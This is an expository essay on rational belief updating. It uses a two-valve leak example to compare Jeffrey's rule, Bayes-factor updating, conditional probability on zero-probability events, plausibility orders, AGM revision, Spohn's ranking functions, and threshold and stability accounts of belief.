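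A record of past reports won't always help either. Suppose the neighbour has said "A leaks" at 60% of tanks and "B leaks" at 40%. Those figures could come from the coin-tossing neighbour or from a neighbourhood where two valves never leak at once, in which case plain conditioning is right. Richard Gill, Mark van der Laan and James Robins proved in 1997 that, with finitely many possible reports, the frequencies of those reports can never rule out coarsening at random. This matters in medical trials, where some patients drop out before anyone measures the drug's effect on them. Analysts may assume that the drug works the same way in patients who left as in those who stayed, but Grünwald and Halpern mention a study in which the physicians judged the effects to be very different.

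### Evidence that makes nothing certain

Now suppose that the plumber phones on a bad line. The agent thinks it heard "A leaks", but it isn't sure, and its probability for *p* goes from 0.7 to 0.9. There is no world to delete. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. Let $E_1, \dots, E_n$ be a partition and let $q_i$ be the new probability of $E_i$. Then

$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = q_1 P_{\text{old}}(H \mid E_1) + \dots + q_n P_{\text{old}}(H \mid E_n).$$

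In the example the partition is *p* and its negation. World *a* had 0.714 of the probability of *p*, so it gets 0.9 × 0.714 = 0.643. World *c* gets the remaining 0.257 of the 0.9, and *b* gets 0.1. The probability that B leaks falls from 0.5 to 0.357. Plain conditioning is the special case where one of the $q_i$ is 1. If none of them is 0, every world that had a nonzero probability still has one, so a later call can still raise the probability of *b*.

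The rule assumes *rigidity*, meaning that the experience changes the probabilities of the $E_i$ but not the probabilities of anything else *given* one of them. Diaconis and Zabell (1982), in *Updating Subjective Probability*, state that Jeffrey's rule is valid whenever some partition meets this condition. In one of their examples, an agent considers the eight possible sequences of three digits, each a one or a zero. If the agent treats sequences with the same number of ones as equally likely, both before and after it changes its mind, it has to reassess only the probabilities of getting zero, one, two or three ones.

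Rigidity fails if the plumber's voice sounds alarmed, as it might if both valves were leaking, because the ratio of *a* to *c* should then change as well. It also fails if the caller is the neighbour, who is less likely to say "A leaks" in *c* than in *a*, whether or not the line is bad. This violates the selection condition that Grünwald and Halpern derive for Jeffrey's rule, which requires that within each $E_i$ the chance of getting the message be the same in every world.

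In *Fine-Grained Evidence*, Yablo (2026) objects to rigidity even when the agent becomes certain of $E$, because learning that $E$ is true may also change the agent's mind about *how* it is true. His alternative lets an experience change both the probability of $E$ and the probabilities of the different ways for $E$ to be true. A defender of conditioning can reply that such an agent has learned something more specific than $E$ and should condition on that, but this reply requires a proposition that captures what the agent learned.

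In *Bayes rules all*, Gyenis suggests that Jeffrey's rule is better understood as a way to update on evidence that is certain but unspecified. On this reading, the agent on the phone is certain of the exact noise it heard but can't put it into words, and 0.9 sums up the noise's effect.

A more familiar complaint is that the order of the inputs matters. Suppose that another bad call puts the probability of *q*, "B leaks", at 0.8. The table gives the results for the two orders:

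| World | *p* to 0.9, then *q* to 0.8 | *q* to 0.8, then *p* to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| *a*: only A leaks | 0.200 | 0.346 |
| *b*: only B leaks | 0.224 | 0.100 |
| *c*: both leak | 0.576 | 0.554 |

The input applied last gets exactly the value it specifies, but it changes the value set by the earlier input. In the first order, *p* ends at 0.776, not 0.9. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) advises care when two such inputs are incompatible and suggests applying them jointly, as a mixture, rather than one after the other.

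The usual reply is that the two columns describe different evidence. Before any calls, *q* stood at 0.5, so a call that takes it to 0.8 multiplies its odds by 4. After the call about A, *q* stood at only 0.357, so a call that takes it to 0.8 multiplies its odds by 7.2. Hartry Field proposed in 1978 to describe the input by its strength rather than by the probability the agent ends up with. Wagner (2002), in *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity*, defends a variant of this, on which two experiences count as the same evidence if they have the same Bayes factor, the number by which they multiply the odds. The first call about A took the odds on *p* from 7:3 to 9:1, a factor of about 3.86. If the agent applies 3.86 to *p* and 4 to *q*, it ends with 0.310 for *a*, 0.193 for *b* and 0.497 for *c* in either order, because the order of multiplication doesn't affect the result.

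This seems right as an account of evidence, but it means that repeating a report can change *p* again. Under Jeffrey's rule, a second call that puts *p* at 0.9 changes nothing if *p* is already 0.9. Under the Bayes-factor rule, another factor of 3.86 raises *p* to 0.972, which is correct if the second call is a fresh inspection but wrong if it is a recording of the first. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018) compares Jeffrey's rule with a likelihood-based rule named after Judea Pearl and suggests that Jeffrey's is for correcting an opinion and Pearl's for improving it. An agent should use Jeffrey's rule when it has a final verdict on *p* that already includes all the evidence, and Pearl's when it has a new clue.

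Some messages don't even supply probabilities for a partition. In Bas van Fraassen's Judy Benjamin problem, a soldier is lost in a region that is half Blue and half Red territory, and each half has a headquarters area and a second area. All four areas are equally likely. Headquarters radios that *if* she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in its headquarters area. A popular general method is to choose the new distribution $P'$ that fits the message and has the smallest *relative entropy*, $\sum_w P'(w) \log \frac{P'(w)}{P(w)}$, which measures how far $P'$ is from the old distribution $P$. The method agrees with Jeffrey's rule wherever that rule applies. But here it raises the probability of Blue territory to about 0.53, and it would raise it for any odds other than even ones. Intuitively, the message gives no information about whether she is in Blue or Red territory. Grünwald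 and Halpern cite a proof by Teddy Seidenfeld that ordinary conditioning can't give the same answer as this method, even on a longer list of possibilities.

### Evidence that had probability 0

Suppose an agent is so sure of valve B that it assigns probability 1 to world *a*, and then sees B drip. The ratio formula then gives 0 divided by 0, as it did when the plumber took back a report. Rewriting the formula as a product, $P(H \mid E)\,P(E) = P(H \cap E)$, doesn't help, because when $P(E) = 0$ the equation holds for any value of $P(H \mid E)$.

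*What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* (Hájek, 2003) argues that an agent who gives a real possibility probability 0 is not always at fault. If a dart with an infinitely fine point lands at random between 0 and 1, at most two points can have a probability of 1/2 or more, at most three can have 1/3 or more, and so on. Only countably many points can therefore have a positive probability, and since there are uncountably many points, the rest must have probability 0. Yet it makes sense to ask for the probability that the dart landed on 1/4, given that it landed on either 1/4 or 3/4, and the answer is surely one half.

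Hájek objects to replacing the zero probabilities with infinitesimals, numbers above 0 but below every positive real number, because nobody can specify which infinitesimal a given point is supposed to have. Another of his examples involves no zero probabilities. The probability that a coin lands heads, given that Joe tosses it fairly, is one half, even for someone who doesn't know who Joe is and assigns no probability to his tossing it. Hájek concludes that conditional probability should be basic and unconditional probability derived from it.

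Karl Popper and the mathematician Alfréd Rényi had worked out theories of this kind in the 1950s. In the version that Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, sets out, the main rules for the two-place function $P(H \mid E)$ are:

1. $P(E \mid E) = 1$.
2. If $H_1$ and $H_2$ exclude each other, $P(H_1 \cup H_2 \mid E) = P(H_1 \mid E) + P(H_2 \mid E)$.
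3. If $H$ implies $F$ and $F$ implies $E$, then $P(H \mid E) = P(H \mid F) \times P(F \mid E)$.

The unconditional probability of $H$ is its probability given the set of all worlds. Putting that set in place of $E$ in the third rule gives back the ratio formula whenever $F$ has positive probability. When it doesn't, the agent's conditional probabilities are extra facts about its opinions. The agent that trusted valve B can simply have 0.6 as its probability for *b* given *q*, and 0.4 for *c*. (Rényi's later theory, which he designed for a problem in statistics, gives up these zero cases again.)

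*Layered* probabilities, also called lexicographic, offer a more concrete picture. The agent has a first distribution, a second for use if the first fails, and perhaps more. Halpern compares them to a series of hypotheses about how the world works. To condition on $E$, the agent discards every layer that gives $E$ probability 0 and conditions each of the others in the ordinary way. For the agent with the trusted valve, the steps are:

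| Layer | *a* | *b* | *c* | After *q* | After *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0 | discarded | *a* 1 |
| Second | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | *b* 0.6, *c* 0.4 | *c* 1 |

If the agent hears *p* first, it still uses the first layer and remains certain that only A leaks. If it then hears *q*, it switches to the second layer and becomes certain that both leak. A plausibility order also prepares an agent for surprising evidence, but without numerical probabilities.

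With finitely many worlds, the two approaches are equivalent if the layers don't overlap and the agent can condition on any set of worlds except the empty one. With infinitely many, primitive conditional probabilities can represent some beliefs that layers can't. *Conditional Probabilities* (Easwaran 2019) describes an example from Robert Stalnaker in which one natural number is the true one and, given any finite set of candidates, each is equally likely. The first layer that gives any number a positive probability would have to give every other number the same probability, and infinitely many equal positive probabilities can't add up to 1.

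Neither approach helps an agent that has learned *p* and then learns that *p* was false, because it has already deleted *b* from every layer. Popper's own axioms do assign a value in this case, but the value is uselessly 1 for every proposition. Corrected errors need a different treatment. Easwaran therefore rejects Hájek's claim that, after a coin has landed heads, the probability of tails given tails is still 1. Nothing that people use conditional probabilities for, such as updating or making decisions, requires conditioning on something already ruled out. Easwaran would say of Joe's coin that if the agent's probability for the toss is merely vague, the probability of heads given the toss is one half for every precise value it might have, so the ratio formula still works.

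He accepts cases like the dart, but argues that a function of $H$ and $E$ alone isn't enough for them. Suppose a point is chosen at random on a globe, and an agent learns which circle through the two poles it lies on. The band within 30 degrees of the equator covers half the globe, and the caps more than 60 degrees from the equator cover about 13%, but the band and the caps each take up a third of every such circle. If the agent spread its probability evenly round the circle, it would know before the measurement that its probability for the band would fall from 1/2 to 1/3, whichever circle came up. To avoid this, it must keep the band at 1/2 and the caps at 13%. If the poles are instead placed a quarter of the way round the same circle, the band and the caps change places, and the stretches that had a probability of 1/2 now have 13%. The evidence is the same circle in both cases, so the agent's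 probabilities must depend on which measurement produced it.

A two-place function gives only one set of probabilities for the circle, so it will be wrong for some measurement. *Conditional Probability Is Not Countably Additive* argues that primitive conditional probability has a related problem, which is that the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive propositions, even countably many, need not add up to the probability that one of them is true. Easwaran prefers a function with a third place, for the partition from which the evidence came. He defends the extra place by comparing the globe with a puzzle much like Monty Hall, in which a prisoner who asks a guard for a name has to consider which other name the guard might have given.

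## Plausibility orders and how to condition them

An agent can also condition a plausibility order, which uses no probabilities. Our example is again the order with *a* (only A leaks) first, then *b* (only B leaks), then *c* (both leak). The notation $w \preceq v$ means that *w* is at least as plausible as *v*. The order must compare every pair of worlds, though it may rank them equal, and it must be transitive: if $w \preceq v$ and $v \preceq u$, then $w \preceq u$. Logicians call such a relation a *total preorder*.

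For any set of worlds $E$, let $\min(E)$ be the set of its most plausible members:

$$\min(E) = \{w \in E : w \preceq v \text{ for every } v \in E\}.$$

As defined earlier, the agent believes $H$ when $\min(S) \subseteq H$, where $S$ is the set of all worlds on the agent's list. The agent believes $H$ *conditional on* $E$ when $\min(E) \subseteq H$, meaning that $H$ is true in all the most plausible worlds where $E$ is true. The most plausible world in *q* = {*b*, *c*} is *b*, so conditional on a leak at B the agent believes that A is sound.

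A conditional belief differs from a belief in an "if" statement of elementary logic, which is true whenever its first half is false. The agent believes that B does not leak, so it also believes, in the logical sense, that if B leaks, A leaks. But conditional on B leaking, it believes that A does not leak. Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn make the same point in *Ranking Theory* with a creature called Tweetie. Someone who believes Tweetie is not a penguin also believes "either Tweetie is not a penguin or it can fly", but may well believe, conditional on Tweetie being a penguin, that it can't fly.

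### Deletion without rescaling

To condition an order on $E$, the agent deletes every world outside $E$ and leaves the order of the others alone. In symbols, the new list and the new order are

$$S' = S \cap E, \qquad \preceq' \; = \; \preceq \cap \,(S' \times S').$$

With no probabilities to add up to 1, there is nothing to rescale. The plumber's two reports, *p* ("A leaks") and *q* ("B leaks"), have these effects:

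| Evidence so far | Worlds left, most plausible first | The agent believes |
|---|---|---|
| none | *a*, *b*, *c* | only A leaks |
| *p* | *a*, *c* | only A leaks |
| *p* and *q* | *c* | both leak |

After the deletion, the most plausible worlds are those in $\min(E)$, so the agent comes to believe exactly what it already believed conditional on $E$. This matches the rule for probabilities. Kern-Isberner and Spohn (2024) remark in *Inductive Reasoning, Conditionals, and Belief Dynamics* that every other rule of belief change they know of also relies on some notion of a conditional state. The order of the reports makes no difference here either, because the same worlds remain both ways.

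The first report doesn't change the agent's beliefs, since the agent already believed that A leaks, but it does delete *b*. Before the report, learning of a leak at B would have led the agent to *b*, and now it leads the agent to *c*. Baltag and colleagues therefore call conditioning conservative but not *strongly* conservative, because evidence that the agent already believed leaves its beliefs unchanged but may still change its plausibility order.

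An agent that kept only its beliefs, without the lower part of the order, could not handle evidence that contradicted them. If it remembered only {*a*} and then saw B drip, it would delete its one world. Every proposition is trivially true in all the worlds of an empty list, so the agent would believe both that A leaks and that it does not. Van Benthem and Smets (2015), in *Dynamic Logics of Belief Change*, describe this failure in some earlier models of belief and use plausibility orders to avoid it.

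### What the evidence leaves to the order

The evidence determines which worlds survive, and the order alone determines which survivors the agent believes in. Take again the two agents from the beginning, who share all their beliefs but rank the worlds differently:

| Evidence so far | Agent with the order *a*, *b*, *c* | Agent with the order *a*, *c*, *b* |
|---|---|---|
| none | only A leaks | only A leaks |
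| *q* | only B leaks | both leak |
| *q* and *p* | both leak | both leak |

After *q*, both conclusions fit the evidence. Further drips from B will not make the agents agree, but a drip from A will. If A is sound, it will never drip, so the second agent will go on believing that both valves leak, however long it watches.

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why two people might have such different orders. Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy for the steel industry and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently, but Bob infers the second from the first because he believes that Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party will not support it, Abe still expects her to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to. They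 agreed on the most plausible world but disagreed about which world was most plausible among those where the party does not support the subsidy.

The difference shows up in their conditional beliefs even before the news arrives. What an agent believes conditional on {*b*, *c*} shows how it ranks *b* and *c*. Spohn proves in *Ordinal Conditional Functions* that an agent's conditional beliefs determine its whole ordering of worlds. He considers a complete scheme of responses, which assigns to every possible piece of evidence the set of worlds that the agent would then believe in. The response to $E$ must be a non-empty subset of $E$, and if that response is compatible with $F$, the response to $E \cap F$ must be the part of the response to $E$ that lies in $F$. Schemes that meet these two conditions correspond one-to-one with orderings of the worlds into layers in which every non-empty set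 of worlds has a most plausible member.

### Success, preservation and Grove's spheres

The AGM theory arrives at the same orders from another direction. It starts with requirements on a single revision and mentions neither worlds nor rankings. Let $K$ be the set of propositions that the agent believes, and $K * E$ the set that it believes after revising by $E$. Two of the eight requirements, which the theory calls postulates, matter most for what follows:

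- *Success*: $E \in K * E$. The agent believes what it has just learned.
- *Preservation*: if $\neg E \notin K$, then $K \subseteq K * E$. If the agent did not believe that $E$ was false, it keeps all its old beliefs.

Conditioning an order satisfies both success and preservation. Success holds because $\min(E)$ is a subset of $E$. Preservation holds because, if the agent did not believe $\neg E$, then $E$ is true in some of its most plausible worlds. Those worlds are also the most plausible ones in $E$, so $\min(E) = \min(S) \cap E$, and anything true throughout $\min(S)$ is true throughout this subset. For example, if an agent ranks *a* and *b* as tied for most plausible, it believes that exactly one valve leaks. When it learns *p*, it keeps that belief and also comes to believe that the leak is at A. Preservation doesn't apply to the agent that starts out believing *a* and then learns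 *q*, because *q* contradicts what it believed.

Grove (1988), in *Two modellings for theory change*, connected the postulates with orders. He used a system of nested *spheres*, which are sets of worlds surrounding the agent's present beliefs. With the order *a*, *b*, *c*, the spheres are {*a*}, {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *b*, *c*}. To revise by $E$, the agent finds the smallest sphere that overlaps $E$ and takes the worlds in the overlap as its new beliefs. For *q* this sphere is {*a*, *b*}, and the overlap is {*b*}, as before. According to Grove's theorem, a way of revising satisfies all the AGM postulates if and only if, for each set of beliefs, some such system of spheres, or equivalently some plausibility order, produces it. His proof that spheres satisfy the postulates contained an error, which *On An Error In Grove's Proof* points out and repairs in two ways.

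The theorem covers only one step and does not determine which order the agent has afterwards. The agent could delete worlds and keep the order of the rest, but Baltag and colleagues note that the rules that reorder worlds without deleting any also satisfy the AGM postulates.

Preservation depends on the order being a total preorder. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (Booth and Varzinczak, 2026) studies orders in which each world has a range of plausibility instead of a single place, and one world beats another only if its whole range is better. One of the paper's examples carries over to the valves. With 0 as the best, let *a* range from 0 to 1, *b* from 0 to 3, and *c* from 2 to 3. Then *a* beats *c*, but *b* overlaps with both. The agent believes what is true in every unbeaten world, so it believes that exactly one valve leaks. Seeing B drip is compatible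 with this belief, but it rules out *a*, the only world that beat *c*, so the agent stops believing that exactly one valve leaks. Someone who thinks plausibility is this imprecise has a reason to doubt preservation.

Preservation also causes a problem if conditional beliefs are counted as members of $K$. The agent that ranks *a* and *b* equal first, with *c* below them, believes conditional on a leak at B that A is sound. If it then learns that A leaks, it should drop "if B leaks, A is sound". But it had not ruled out a leak at A, so preservation would require it to keep the conditional if that were one of its beliefs. Van Benthem and Smets report Gärdenfors's general proof that such conditionals, an idea of Frank Ramsey's from 1929, are essentially incompatible with the AGM postulates. The account given here avoids the conflict because the agent's conditional beliefs are facts about its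 order, and $K$ contains only propositions about the valves.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls success the most controversial of the basic postulates for revision, because an agent may find some statements so implausible that nothing could make it believe them. Booth and Varzinczak give the example of someone who says that their five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles today. A sensible listener might not believe this at first, but accept it after hearing that the King had visited a local school. Van Benthem and Smets object that a single new report can override long contrary experience. They add that success can fail for information about the agent's own beliefs. "B leaks and you don't believe it" may be true when said, but it becomes false once the agent accepts that B leaks. The valve observations avoid this last problem because they concern only the valves. They avoid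 the other problems only if the agent can trust its observations.

### Spohn's ranks

Spohn's *ranking functions* record how far apart the worlds are, which a bare order doesn't. A ranking function $\kappa$ gives each world a whole number, its grade of disbelief, and at least one world gets 0. The rank of a proposition is the lowest rank among its worlds. The agent believes $H$ if $\kappa(\neg H) > 0$, and $\kappa(\neg H)$ is the firmness of that belief. If *a* has rank 0, *b* rank 1 and *c* rank 4, the agent believes with firmness 1 that A leaks, because *b* is the only world where A does not leak. It believes with firmness 4 that exactly one valve leaks.

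Conditioning on $E$ deletes the worlds outside $E$ and shifts the others so that the best of them has rank 0:

$$\kappa(w \mid E) = \kappa(w) - \kappa(E) \qquad \text{for } w \in E.$$

Conditioning on *q* moves *b* from rank 1 to 0 and *c* from 4 to 3. The formula is the ratio formula with subtraction in place of division, so it preserves the differences between the ranks of surviving worlds rather than the ratios of their probabilities. When the evidence is certain, the numbers affect only how firmly the agent believes things. It believes the same things as it would with the bare order, because the lowest-ranked survivors are the most plausible ones.

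The numbers matter for beliefs when the evidence is uncertain. Spohn tried two ways of reordering worlds without numbers and found that one treated the evidence as almost beyond doubt and the other as barely reliable. He concluded that the right firmness differs from case to case and has to be a separate input. To accept $E$ with firmness $n$, the agent shifts the worlds in $E$ down until the best has rank 0, and shifts the worlds outside $E$ until the best of them has rank $n$:

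$$\kappa_{E,n}(w) = \begin{cases} \kappa(w \mid E) & \text{if } w \in E,\\ \kappa(w \mid \neg E) + n & \text{if } w \notin E.\end{cases}$$

Like Jeffrey's rule for probabilities, this leaves everything conditional on $E$ and on $\neg E$ unchanged. Suppose two agents both put the worlds in the order *a*, *b*, *c*, but the first gives *c* rank 2 and the second gives it rank 4. Each hears *q* and then *p* over a bad telephone line and accepts both reports with firmness 2.

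| World | First agent: start | after *q* | after *p* too | Second agent: start | after *q* | after *p* too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: only A leaks | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| *b*: only B leaks | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| *c*: both leak | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The first agent ends up believing that both valves leak. The second finds that less plausible than the first call being wrong, so it returns to *a*. The order alone does not determine this difference, since both agents started with the same one. Ranks also make a change reversible. If the second agent, after hearing only *q*, accepts "B does not leak" with firmness 1, its ranks go back to 0, 1 and 4.

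Ranks can also represent evidence that weakens a belief without overturning it. Huber's *Ranking Theory* gives the example of a football fan who believes their team will win and then learns that the captain is unfit. The fan may still expect a win, but less firmly. If evidence were relevant only when it made the fan give up the belief, the captain's fitness would count as irrelevant.

All this requires the numbers to mean something. Huber interprets the rank of a disbelieved proposition as the number of independent, minimally reliable sources that would have to assert it before the agent stopped disbelieving it. Kern-Isberner and colleagues cite Matthias Hild and Spohn's result that the way an agent gives up beliefs one after another can determine its ranks up to a choice of unit. Comparing two agents, as in the table, therefore assumes that they share a unit, and nobody has yet worked out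 what follows if they don't.

Kern-Isberner and Spohn allow ranks to be read as rough probabilities on a logarithmic scale. Ranks 0, 1 and 4 might then stand for something like 1, one in a hundred and one in a hundred million. Kern-Isberner and colleagues nevertheless resist equating ranks with probabilities, because an agent with ranks always believes the conjunction of any two things it believes, whereas two propositions can each pass a probability threshold even though their conjunction does not.

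### When no world is most plausible

Among three worlds there is always a most plausible one, or a tie for most plausible, but among infinitely many there may be neither. Suppose the inspector of a very long pipeline sets no upper limit on the number of leaks and always considers a larger number more plausible than a smaller one. Then for every world there is a more plausible one, so $\min(S)$ is empty. Since the empty set is a subset of every proposition, the definition of belief used so far implies that the inspector believes everything, including contradictions.

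An order is *well-founded* if every non-empty set of worlds has a most plausible member. Equivalently, there is no infinite sequence of worlds, each more plausible than the last. Spohn's ranks guarantee this, because every non-empty set of whole numbers has a smallest member. Grove's condition on spheres is slightly weaker. It requires a smallest overlapping sphere only for each consistent proposition that a sentence of the language can express. Huber notes that this is a version of the "limit assumption", which David Lewis rejected in his theory of counterfactuals.

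Baltag and colleagues do without well-foundedness, because it would leave some learnable problems out of reach for every method based on belief revision. They use a more general definition of belief:

$$\text{the agent believes } H \text{ if there is a world } w \text{ such that } u \in H \text{ for every } u \preceq w.$$

In other words, $H$ is true from some point in the order upwards. For belief conditional on $E$, both $w$ and $u$ must be worlds in $E$. If the order is well-founded, this definition agrees with the simpler one, since $w$ can be a most plausible world.

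By this definition the inspector believes, for every whole number, that there are more leaks than that. Any finite set of these beliefs can be true together, because they all hold far enough up the order. But they can't all be true, since every world on the list has a finite number of leaks. If the inspector then learns that there are at most fifty leaks, conditioning leaves a finite list whose most plausible world has fifty, so the inspector believes that there are exactly fifty.

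## Whether belief can follow probability

An agent can assign each world a probability and also rank the worlds by plausibility. If it conditions both the probabilities and the ranking on the same evidence, its new beliefs ought to fit its new probabilities.

One way to guarantee this is to rank the worlds by probability. The order used so far ranks them this way, with *a* (only A leaks) at 0.5, *b* (only B leaks) at 0.3 and *c* (both leak) at 0.2. Conditioning preserves the probability ratios between the remaining worlds, so the order still matches the probabilities after any evidence. But the agent believes whatever is true in the most likely world, even if that world is unlikely. In a thousand-ticket lottery where one ticket is very slightly favoured, it would believe that ticket will win. An agent could instead believe only what has probability 1. This also keeps belief consistent with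 probability, but the agent would have hardly any beliefs about uncertain matters.

Most proposals lie between these extremes. A rule that turns probabilities into beliefs is an *acceptance rule*. Let $B_P$ be the strongest proposition that the rule tells an agent with probabilities $P$ to believe, and $B_P * E$ what the agent believes after revising by $E$. Lin and Kelly (2012), in *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning*, say that the rule *tracks* conditioning if

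$$B_P * E = B_{P(\cdot \mid E)} \qquad \text{whenever } P(E) > 0.$$

In other words, forming beliefs and then revising them gives the same result as conditioning the probabilities and then forming beliefs. One could make this true by defining revision that way, so the question is whether revision can also follow reasonable principles, such as the AGM postulates.

### A fixed threshold

The simplest acceptance rule is to believe a proposition if and only if its probability reaches a fixed threshold, say 0.75. Philosophers call this the Lockean thesis. Apart from what it is certain of, the valve agent then believes only that exactly one valve leaks, which has probability 0.8. When the plumber reports *p*, "A leaks", that probability falls to 0.714, below the threshold, so the agent gives up the belief even though *p* is compatible with it. This violates preservation, the postulate that evidence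 compatible with an agent's beliefs never removes any of them.

In *Two Approaches to Belief Revision*, Shear and Fitelson (2018) work out how far threshold belief and AGM differ. They concentrate on agents whose beliefs are consistent and *closed*, meaning that the agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. If an agent's beliefs meet both conditions before and after it receives the evidence, the two approaches can disagree only about preservation, and only if the threshold is above 0.618 (the inverse of the golden ratio) and below 1.

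A short proof shows where the unusual number comes from. Suppose an agent with threshold $t$ believes $H$, learns $E$, which is compatible with its beliefs, and then stops believing $H$. Let $x$ be the prior probability that $H$ and $E$ are both true.

1. The agent did not already believe $E$. If it had, it would have believed "$H$ and $E$", so $x$ would have been at least $t$, and $P(H \mid E)$, which is never less than $x$, would have been high enough to keep $H$. So $P(E) < t$.
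2. The agent lost $H$, so $x / P(E) < t$, and therefore $x < t^2$.
3. The agent did not believe "$H$ and $E$ are not both true", because together with $H$ this would have ruled out $E$. So $1 - x < t$.

Together these give $1 - t < x < t^2$, which is possible only if $t^2 + t > 1$, that is, if $t$ is above about 0.618.

A lower threshold therefore avoids the conflict, but it makes the agent's beliefs less likely to be closed. With a threshold of 0.6, the valve agent believes that A leaks (0.7) and that exactly one valve leaks (0.8), but not that only A leaks (0.5), which follows from the other two. The *lottery paradox*, which Henry Kyburg published in 1961, is a worse case. In a fair lottery with four tickets, each ticket has a 0.75 chance of losing. An agent with a threshold of 0.75 believes of each ticket that it will lose, while being certain that one will win. With a higher threshold,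 the same paradox arises in a lottery with more tickets.

Shear and Fitelson accept inconsistent beliefs because they think consistency is too much to demand of every rational agent. They defend the threshold with a scoring argument based on a theorem by Kevin Dorst. Suppose a true belief earns 1 point and a false one loses 3. A belief then has a positive expected score only if its probability is above 0.75. "Exactly one valve leaks" has an expected score of 0.2 at the start and about −0.14 after the agent learns *p*, yet AGM revision requires the agent to keep believing it. They conclude that AGM is the more risk-seeking policy.

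Lin and Kelly raise a problem that a higher threshold does not solve. In their three-ticket lottery, ticket 1 has a probability of 0.5 of winning, and tickets 2 and 3 have 0.25 each. With a threshold of 0.75, the agent believes that tickets 2 and 3 will lose and infers that ticket 1 will win. Then the organisers withdraw ticket 3. The agent already believed that ticket 3 would lose, and its withdrawal raises ticket 1's probability of winning to 2/3, but the agent stops believing that ticket 1 will win because 2/3 is below the threshold.

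Different thresholds for different propositions cause a different problem. Suppose the agent needs a probability of 0.6 to believe that a ticket will win but 0.8 to believe that one will lose. At first it has no view about ticket 2. If it learns that ticket 3 has won, it will believe that ticket 2 has lost. If it learns that ticket 3 has lost, ticket 1's probability of winning rises to 2/3, so the agent will believe that ticket 1 will win and therefore that ticket 2 will lose. The agent can foresee that it will believe ticket 2 loses in either case, yet it doesn't believe this now. According to Lin and Kelly, no choice of thresholds below 1 avoids both problems with three or more tickets.

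### Belief that stays probable

Leitgeb (2014), in *The Stability Theory of Belief*, replaces high probability with probability that stays high. In the simplest version, a set of worlds $X$ is *stable* if

$$P(X \mid E) > \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every } E \text{ compatible with } X \text{ that has } P(E) > 0,$$

and the agent believes the smallest stable set. If there are finitely many worlds, all with positive probability, $X$ is stable exactly when each world in it is more probable than all the worlds outside it put together. This is because the worst evidence for $X$ leaves only its least probable world and everything outside $X$.

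For the valves, {*a*} is not stable, since 0.5 is not greater than 0.3 + 0.2, but {*a*, *b*} is, since 0.3 is greater than 0.2. So the agent believes that exactly one valve leaks. When the agent learns *p*, the smallest stable set becomes {*a*}, and when it learns *q* ("B leaks") instead, the set becomes {*b*}, so it keeps its belief in both cases. Preservation holds in general. If $X$ is stable and $E$ is compatible with it, the part of $X$ inside $E$ is stable after conditioning on $E$, because conditioning preserves the probability ratios between worlds in $E$ and adds no worlds outside $X$.

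The rule also violates AGM by letting the agent conclude too much. Suppose the agent asks the plumber whether both valves leak. If the plumber says no, the agent learns only what it already believed. But the probability of *a* rises to 0.625, which makes {*a*} stable, so the agent concludes that only A leaks. This violates *inclusion*, the AGM postulate that every new belief must follow from the old beliefs together with the evidence. If the plumber says yes, the agent also concludes that A leaks. It will therefore believe that A leaks whatever the plumber says, even though it doesn't believe this before asking.

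It also means that the agent is not conditioning a plausibility order. If neither *a* nor *b* is less plausible than any other world on the full list, deleting *c* can't make *b* less plausible than *a*. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (Mierzewski, 2025) describes exactly the revisions this rule produces. They track conditioning but depend on comparisons between *sets* of worlds that no ranking of single worlds can express.

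Leitgeb's later theory, the Humean thesis, lets the agent believe any stable set, not just the smallest. The agent may then stay with {*a*, *b*} after hearing that only one valve leaks, and AGM revision always leads to a stable set. But the agent's beliefs no longer depend on its probabilities alone, and the probability that suffices for belief has to shift. After *q*, a probability of 0.6 is enough for the agent to believe that only B leaks, but after the plumber's "no", 0.625 is not enough for it to believe that only A leaks. Mierzewski doubts that anyone would find this shift rational without already accepting the AGM postulates.

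### Odds between worlds

Lin and Kelly's own rule, which Isaac Levi had considered earlier, compares each world with the most probable one. With a cut-off of 0.5, the agent rejects every world that is less than half as probable as the most probable world. At the start, the agent rejects *c*, since 0.2 is less than half of 0.5, and keeps *b*. After *p*, it rejects *c* again. After *q*, *b* has probability 0.6 and *c* has 0.4, so the agent keeps both.

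| Rule | At the start | After *p* | After *q* | After "not both" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.75 | {*a*, *b*} | {*a*, *c*} | {*b*, *c*} | {*a*, *b*} |
| Smallest stable set | {*a*, *b*} | {*a*} | {*b*} | {*a*} |
| Odds, cut-off 0.5 | {*a*, *b*} | {*a*} | {*b*, *c*} | {*a*, *b*} |

The odds rule violates preservation at *q*, where the agent stops believing that exactly one valve leaks. Lin and Kelly think the agent is right to stop, and give an example. You know that at most one of your friends Nogot and Havit owns a Ford. Nogot shows you car keys, so you believe that one of them owns a Ford. Then you learn that Nogot was pretending to own one. Havit may still own a Ford, but you have lost your main reason for believing that either of them does, and it seems sensible to drop the belief. In the valve example, *a* was likewise the main reason for believing that exactly one valve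 leaks.

Lin's *Belief Revision Theory* adapts a counterexample from Robert Stalnaker that doesn't mention probabilities. Someone believes that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. They learn that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots, so they suspend judgment about whether those two are Italian or French, but still believe that Satie is French. Then they learn that Verdi and Satie are compatriots. This is compatible with what they now believe, since Verdi may be French. Yet all three composers must now share a nationality, and it seems reasonable to stop believing that Satie is French. These examples make Preservation look too strong for beliefs that are less than certain, though it is hard to dispute for certain ones.

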